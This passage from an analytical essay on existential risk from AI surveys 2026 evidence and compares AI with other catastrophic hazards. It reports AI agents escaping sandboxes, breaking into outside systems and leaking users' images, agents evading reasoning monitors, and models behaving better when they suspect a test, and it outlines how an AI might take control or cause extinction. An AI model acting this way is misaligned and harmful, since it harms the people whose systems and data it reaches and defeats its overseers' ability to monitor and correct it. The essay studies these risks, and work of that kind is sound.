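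Several of the earlier objections don't apply to this scenario. It doesn't require AI to have an urge to dominate, since every system might do exactly what its owner asked. Slow adoption would delay the process without stopping it. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe would still exist, but people would deliberately pass them one by one because each step was profitable.

A more serious problem for the theory is that people might resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would hold it back. In their account, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks history makes this implausible because people act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail rush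 to withdraw their money, which can cause it to fail. Similarly, workers and voters who expect AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it does.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people who hold out against AI to lose to competitors who don't, and warn that AI could give governments new ways to shape what citizens think. But holding out is a competitive disadvantage only when others don't do the same. A law binding every company in a country would remove much of the competitive pressure there, and an international agreement could remove it between countries.

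Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. The resistance he predicts might keep people in charge, but it could also lead to serious conflict while the machines were still easy to switch off, so he doesn't conclude that the future is safe.

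## What do today's AI systems show?

Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can test existing systems and check which steps of the argument the results support. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Bengio, concluded that existing systems couldn't cause people to lose control of AI. According to Axios's list, AI would first have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It has improved at some of these since February, most visibly at getting into computers it wasn't meant to reach.

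### Famous problems and ordinary work

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that people can build a superintelligence. OpenAI followed its September work on the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, though they complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it. In the same month, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI.

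Another AI result also contradicted what many mathematicians expected, this time about multiplying two large grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians had spent decades finding faster methods, and many thought the best possible one would take only about n². OpenAI claims its AI proved that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

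AI does less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Their best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a paid contractor.

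The difference is probably due to the fact that a computer can check a proof. Developers can let a model try a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed, but nobody can automatically grade the choice of which finding should open a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity, where a computer can likewise check whether a break-in worked.

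Epoch's test is good evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived, but weaker evidence of safety, because a system that writes mediocre reports could still be excellent at hacking. However, a takeover would also involve many tasks with no answer key, such as winning over allies or hiding a laboratory for years, and these look more like Epoch's tasks than like mathematics.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

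METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed outside study of whether recursive self-improvement has begun. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with easily graded answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

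The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1, the pace would have hardly increased.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't causing the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

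Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work but depends on them for access.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Models improve partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve at more than twice their old pace to double the overall pace, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

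Finding better methods in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case progress rises with the square root of the work done:

pace of new methods ∝ √(computing power × researchers' work)

With the same computing power, researchers would have to get four times as much done to double the pace, and nine times as much to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

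Other estimates are lower. In a July note, METR (2026) used the same kind of formula to estimate that an eightfold increase in code would let Anthropic's researchers get about 2.8 times (√8) as much done, if coding had taken half their time. This leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job, so the true figure could be higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), people typically said AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, and METR suspected that even this was too high. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may not have become better at judging their effect.

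Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find, which Good and Thorstad disagreed about. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Thorstad's view in the short run. It also found that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

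The Decoder quotes Anthropic as finding it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model the judgement to choose good research directions. Epoch also found models weak at this kind of judgement in its own tasks. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from routine work between rare breakthroughs, and that Claude already does much of that work. A company could improve its models this way at twice the old speed for years without an intelligence explosion.

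In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was accelerating progress. Cotra reports that in the week the review came out, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

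### Escapes and repairs

Thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, shut the agents down and later paused training for two weeks. It has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

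Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins of its own that summer. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test wrongly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press report on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, describes Meta's disclosure.

On 18 August OpenAI announced stricter controls. Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring software would raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to stop the training run or test.

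About a month later, on 20 September, an agent got out again. While working on a task that involved searching for information, it sent questions to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes so that it could fix the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

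These incidents are evidence that companies give capable systems the power to act, sometimes by accident, and that these systems can do things their makers didn't want. Both are premises of the argument. The September case also looks like a very small example of instrumental convergence, because internet access is useful to an agent that has to find information. But this behavior is far from seeking power. An agent that sends questions to a chatbot is taking a shortcut on its task, and one that attacks a real website may have mistaken it for part of the exercise.

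Whether the incidents should make people more confident or more afraid depends on what they had expected. OpenAI could still switch its models off in both July and September, so no incident met the strict definition of loss of control. The company also learned from each failure, as the aviation industry learns from crashes. Anyone who expected the first serious escape to be irreversible should be somewhat reassured.

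On the other hand, the August repairs didn't hold for long, and OpenAI disclosed many of the earlier incidents only while reviewing past activity. Some had probably gone unnoticed at the time, and any count leaves out incidents that nobody has detected. In October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but Reuters noted that the two groups hadn't verified this. The repairs also have to work against the next model, which will probably be better at hacking than the one that exposed the flaw.

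### When a model suspects a test

As well as studying incidents, developers test how models behave before releasing them, and the newest models look much safer in these tests. Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, as low. In one test, researchers weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would take advantage. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and other leading models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misaligned outcomes, and found that Astra caused the fewest.

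Like the blackmail test, these tests can overstate the danger because they create incentives to misbehave that rarely arise in normal use. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested with the same kind of incentive.

Tests can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. Anthropic also noticed that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent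 Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves 3% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it has that suspicion in 96% of tests, researchers will see it misbehave about 4% of the time. If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there about 27% of the time, nearly seven times the rate seen in testing.

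The real difference may be much smaller, or zero. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. It may also consider this during ordinary work, in which case the suspicion would be part of its normal behaviour. Given the 96% figure, researchers can't take a good result at face value, but the figure isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 was pretending.

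An obvious way to find out is to read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This works only if that reasoning is honest and complete, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that it isn't always, according to Fortune. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Even so, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

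In 2025, Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test. When it suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This is some of the better evidence that suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour, though suppressing the patterns may also disturb other things in the model.

The remaining option is to watch models in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its staff's use of a model built for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI suspended access while it worked on better tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and treats monitoring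 models in use and investigating incidents as necessary alongside testing. But watching a model in use can reveal a dangerous habit only after the model has had a chance to act on it, so it is a poor way to learn about a system that could do irreversible harm.

### The ape-language comparison

Some scientists think researchers read far too much into what AI systems do in tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals that people didn't intend.

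The best known of those apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a word, but she might equally have noticed some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to settle the question with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. After studying the videotapes, he concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers' signs to get food and attention, and enthusiasm for the field collapsed.

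Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on scheming. Researchers attribute human motives to a machine, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many also expect to find it, just as Washoe's teachers hoped to find language. A test that tells a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then offers only a forbidden way to do so may merely show that the model follows instructions. Words such as "blackmail" and "escape" also make it easy to imagine that the model has human motives.

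This criticism applies to the blackmail test, as Anthropic's own later work on the causes of the blackmail suggests. It applies less to research that counts how often a behavior occurs and compares the result with a control, as Tice and colleagues did when they trained models on different texts. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that scheming could be a serious risk, but they want researchers to use more of these controls when studying it.

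The incidents of 2026 support another reply. The ape researchers wanted to know what went on in a chimpanzee's mind, so Terrace undermined most of their claim when he showed that Nim was imitating. People who worry about AI are concerned first with what a system will do. Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack whether the agents intended it, copied it from something they had read, or misunderstood their task.

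The cause matters for predicting what a more capable system would do. If the agents didn't recognise the limits of the test, developers can teach them those limits and expect the problem to shrink. If the agents had goals that conflicted with the limits, a more capable system might learn to respect the limits only while somebody was watching. Terrace could tell what caused Nim's behaviour because he had hours of tape. AI companies have far more complete records of what their agents did, but outsiders have seen only a small part of them.

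## How does AI compare with other catastrophic risks?

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a study on how AI might cause extinction. When he described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

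A hazard can be real and still be very unlikely to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

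The two tables below compare superintelligence with five other hazards. Most entries for those five come from that review and from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND wrote for the US government.

| Hazard | Kind of evidence | Past events | Possible death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters, fossils, telescope surveys | An impact 66 million years ago probably ended the dinosaurs | Perhaps everyone, after the largest impacts |
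| Supervolcanoes | Rocks and ice cores | Toba, 74,000 years ago, which people survived | Unknown; mostly through famine |
| Nuclear war | Bombings, weapons tests, climate models | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Billions |
| Pandemics | Long record of natural outbreaks, little on engineered ones | Influenza in 1918 killed 1–5% of humanity | Natural: many millions. Engineered: possibly nearly everyone |
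| Climate change | Measurements and models | Warming now under way | Very large, but extinction looks unlikely |
| Superintelligence | Arguments, and tests of weaker systems | None | Anywhere from nobody to everyone |

Astronomers have enough evidence to calculate the odds of an asteroid impact. They have found about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. The asteroid that probably wiped out the dinosaurs was ten kilometres across, and scholars disagree about whether anyone would survive another that size.

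The highest estimates of deaths from nuclear war depend on a disputed model of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people this way, while another expects less soot and a milder effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think even a full-scale nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave people much less able to cope with whatever came next.

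Disease can come close to wiping out a population that has no immunity. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, according to one estimate. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease could kill everyone.

| Hazard | Could anything kill the last survivors? | Does it adapt to defences? | Warning time | Existing safeguards |
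|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Cold and hunger, after the largest impacts | No | Often decades, if astronomers have tracked it | Sky surveys; NASA has deflected one small asteroid in a test |
| Supervolcanoes | Cold and hunger, for some years | No | Uncertain | Monitoring, but no credible way to prevent an eruption |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear winter, though some islands may escape the worst | Yes, through the people fighting it | Minutes after a launch | Deterrence, treaties |
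| Pandemics | Only if the disease reached isolated groups | Germs evolve, and attackers can plan | Days or weeks, or none if symptoms appear late | Vaccines, surveillance, a ban on biological weapons |
| Climate change | Extreme heat, though the poles would stay cooler | No | Decades | Emissions cuts, adaptation |
| Superintelligence | Possibly the system itself | It could plan around them | Unknown, possibly none | Testing, monitoring and shutdown, all imperfect |

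A superintelligence would differ most from the other hazards in being able to look for survivors and work around defences. An asteroid can't change course to hit a shelter. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* mentions climate models suggesting that southern island countries such as New Zealand would get through a nuclear winter better than most places, but a superintelligence could search for people who took refuge there.

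Some of the other hazards do adapt, but within limits. Generals change their plans when an enemy builds a defence, but they also want to live, which is why deterrence can work. Germs evolve to evade immunity, but evolution favours strains that spread, and a germ that killed its last host would die out too.

Engineered disease is the closest comparison with AI. It comes from a new technology, an attacker could design it to defeat known defences, and nothing like the worst case has happened. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed copies of those in all existing life. Nobody had made any, but the biologists could argue from what they knew about immune systems that the bacteria might spread unchecked. AI researchers have no comparably solid theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

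The entries for superintelligence also look bad partly because I based them on the machine that some researchers fear, since nobody can measure one that doesn't exist.

 

Researchers can measure an asteroid's size and speed, but they have to assume how cunning a superintelligence would be. The comparison gives good reason to think that a hostile superintelligence would be unusually hard to survive, but it is no evidence that one will exist or be hostile. People can also decide not to build such an AI, an option they don't have with volcanoes.

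### What 200,000 years of survival can show

People have always lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, and none of these has killed them all. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to calculate how large the natural risk could be. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant, and call it μ. The chance that humanity survives for t years is then:

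P(survival) = e^(−μt)

Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have only modest confidence that the risk is below that level. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and applying the same 10% standard to its whole history gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

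This method covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, and it helps with hazards whose effects are unclear. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen about every 17,000 years. People would then have lived through about a dozen of them, so a typical one can't be very likely to cause extinction. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption.

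One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of this bias. In the simplest, where the ability to do science arises through a single chance event, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. The effect was small because, if extinction were common, a species that survived long enough to study its past would usually be one that had developed science quickly, and it would find a short history behind it.

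The bias can be larger in the other models, but the calculation fails only if science nearly always takes about 200,000 years to develop. In that case, every species able to look back would see a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed.

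Humanity's long survival can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the 10% standard, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35, because a higher risk would have given us less than a 10% chance of surviving. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so our survival so far is equally consistent with any level of risk from it.

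Nidhi Kalra, who worked on the AI part of RAND's 2024 assessment, told a RAND panel that "we are an incredibly resilient species, looking back over millions of years", according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. People can live almost anywhere, which would help in many disasters, including some that AI might cause. But in those millions of years, people never had to compete with anything more intelligent than themselves.

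The limit may not fully cover natural hazards today either. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, cautions that these hazards would now strike a civilisation with weaknesses that early humans didn't have, a point ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins include in their review. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government mistaking a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but admit that this conclusion is far more speculative than their limit.

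### Ord's odds for the next century

Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three researchers behind that calculation, estimated both kinds of risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates are for an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes more than extinction. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he explained how he thought four of the risks had changed.

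| Hazard | Ord's odds in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not discussed |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| All risks, including others | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Ord warned that his odds show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. AI would still rank well above nuclear war if both numbers were wrong by that much. But if the figure for AI were three times too high and the one for engineered pandemics three times too low, the two would swap places.

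Ord's estimates may be off by more than a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a favorable essay on his book, suggests that even the order of magnitude is uncertain for many of these hazards. It also questions what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord writes mainly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI, and it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 covers them. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the intelligence explosion, has argued that Ord's odds for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

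Ord's reasons for revising his risk estimates are easier to check than the estimates themselves. He lowered his estimate for climate change partly because countries were on course to emit less than the worst scenarios assumed, and because climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that cutting emissions makes the world safer, while the narrower range means that part of the danger was never as great as people had feared.

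He raised his estimate of the risk from nuclear war because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. On pandemics, he weighed the record speed of the COVID-19 vaccines against low spending on preparations for the next outbreak and the possibility that AI would help people make biological weapons.

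Ord thought the race between large companies had raised the risk from AI and that growing attention from governments had lowered it. He found some comfort in language models because they didn't inherently pursue goals and, having learned from human writing, might level off near human ability. Both reasons have since weakened. By November 2025, he was describing models that seek goals and sometimes deceive people, according to a summary of the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). The mathematical results AI produced in autumn 2026 went well beyond what the best human mathematicians had managed.

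### An assessment for Congress

The US government has also compared these hazards. A 2022 law required officials to assess the risks of global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years, and they commissioned RAND to help. On its page for the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND offers estimates of likelihood and consequences "where feasible", but such estimates weren't feasible for AI.

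Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain" because there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They also couldn't confidently judge how much that risk was changing.

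Nuclear war is a more familiar hazard than AI, but it can be almost as hard to predict. Willis and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. As with AI, the risk depends on human decisions and can change quickly. Unlike with AI, scientists understand very well what a nuclear explosion does.

The assessment treats AI partly as something that worsens other hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This complicates any ranking. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, one analyst might count the deaths under AI and another under disease, and adding their estimates together would count the same deaths twice.

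Willis and colleagues also listed ways to reduce each risk. For most hazards, these include ways to cope and recover if the disaster happens, such as stockpiling food in case of a nuclear war or developing medicines faster in a pandemic. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. The options they listed for AI all have to work while people still have control. They are to build safer systems, pause development until safety measures are in place, keep people in charge of important decisions, and retain the ability to undo changes.

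### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

Vermeer's study, which RAND published in May 2025, addressed the question the earlier assessment had left open. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

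The researchers think some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. This is more reassuring than RAND's 2024 assessment, which said that ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause extinction.

Vermeer and his colleagues took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the researchers thought engineered pathogens could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because an AI system would have to reach them too.

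In the third case, AI deliberately changes the climate. The team judged that speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. If an AI system could have huge amounts of them produced without anyone stopping it, the Earth could become too hot for people to live anywhere.

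So the sceptics found two routes to extinction that they couldn't rule out. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He listed four things an AI system would need:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
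3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to support it.

Vermeer thinks an AI system would need all four of these to succeed, but that somebody could plausibly build one that has them, perhaps by accident. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI agents have broken into computers they weren't supposed to reach, and that some of their activity went unnoticed for a time. This meets a small part of the second and third requirements. No system comes close to meeting the fourth, because AI still relies on people for its electricity and chips.

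The first requirement is questionable because a system could kill everyone without having that as its objective. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to be indifferent to people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of an AI system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose. Vermeer's climate case would work similarly if the factories served another goal and the heat were a side effect. Indifference would make some routes to extinction less likely, though, because such a system would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors.

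### Does it have to kill everyone first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, answered the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that the RAND team should have started with how an AI could take control, rather than how it could kill everyone. People who seize power rarely do so by killing the whole population. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The group argues that if an AI system could take control in a similar way, it could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

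The comparison supports the group's point about control, but it also supports Vermeer's about extinction. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which they could not have done without controlling the country. But even with the state's records and police, they failed to find everyone in hiding before the war ended. A superintelligence might be far more thorough, and if it controlled the whole world, there would be no Allied armies to end its rule. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so the example doesn't explain how software would get into that position.

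The group also objects that the study considered only three methods. It argues that a superintelligence would be much more capable than the people trying to predict it, so they can't know it would choose from their list. In the discussion below the reply, one reader answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a method the RAND team had missed. Another asked for a concrete example. The group mentioned ways an AI system might gain power, such as manipulating people's beliefs or hiring people with stolen money, but it didn't name a fourth way to kill everyone.

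Both sides are partly right. Studying three methods, however carefully, can't prove that people are safe. But even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence might do, that doesn't make extinction likely. Physical limits apply to any machine, and the RAND team's work on how hard it is to reach every last person remains useful even if its list of methods is incomplete.

The RAND study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone directly, by means people already understand, would be very difficult. It doesn't measure how hard taking control would be, which is the decisive step in the reply's argument. The reply shows that this step might require few deaths, but it doesn't establish that an AI system could take control, or that a system in control would try to kill people.

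The disagreement also affects which precautions make sense. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, all of which would be worth doing even if AI proved harmless. He also supports AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this "wait and see" approach irresponsible. If AI could take control before it killed many people, better disease surveillance might detect nothing until it was too late.

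## Why is it hard to judge a danger that has never happened?

People often judge the danger of superintelligence by how earlier predictions about technology turned out. Sceptics can find good examples of warnings about disasters that never came, while people who fear AI can find good examples of experts who called something impossible a few years before somebody did it.

### Six earlier alarms

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that people would probably never get commercially useful energy from atoms. One report of the speech used the word "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in the newspaper and was still thinking about it as he walked around London. While crossing a street, he realised that if an atom split by one neutron released two, those two could split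 two more atoms, and so on. A large enough lump of such an element would release enormous energy. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium under a grandstand in Chicago (Wattenberg, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, 1993).

The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He took it for fiction at the time. But the novel later helped him recognise the danger of a nuclear chain reaction, and he gave his 1934 patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

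Szilard's patent was mostly wrong. He didn't know which element would work, and he relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. Beryllium looked promising to him only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. The main idea was correct, but anyone who read the patent in 1934 would have had good reason to ignore it.

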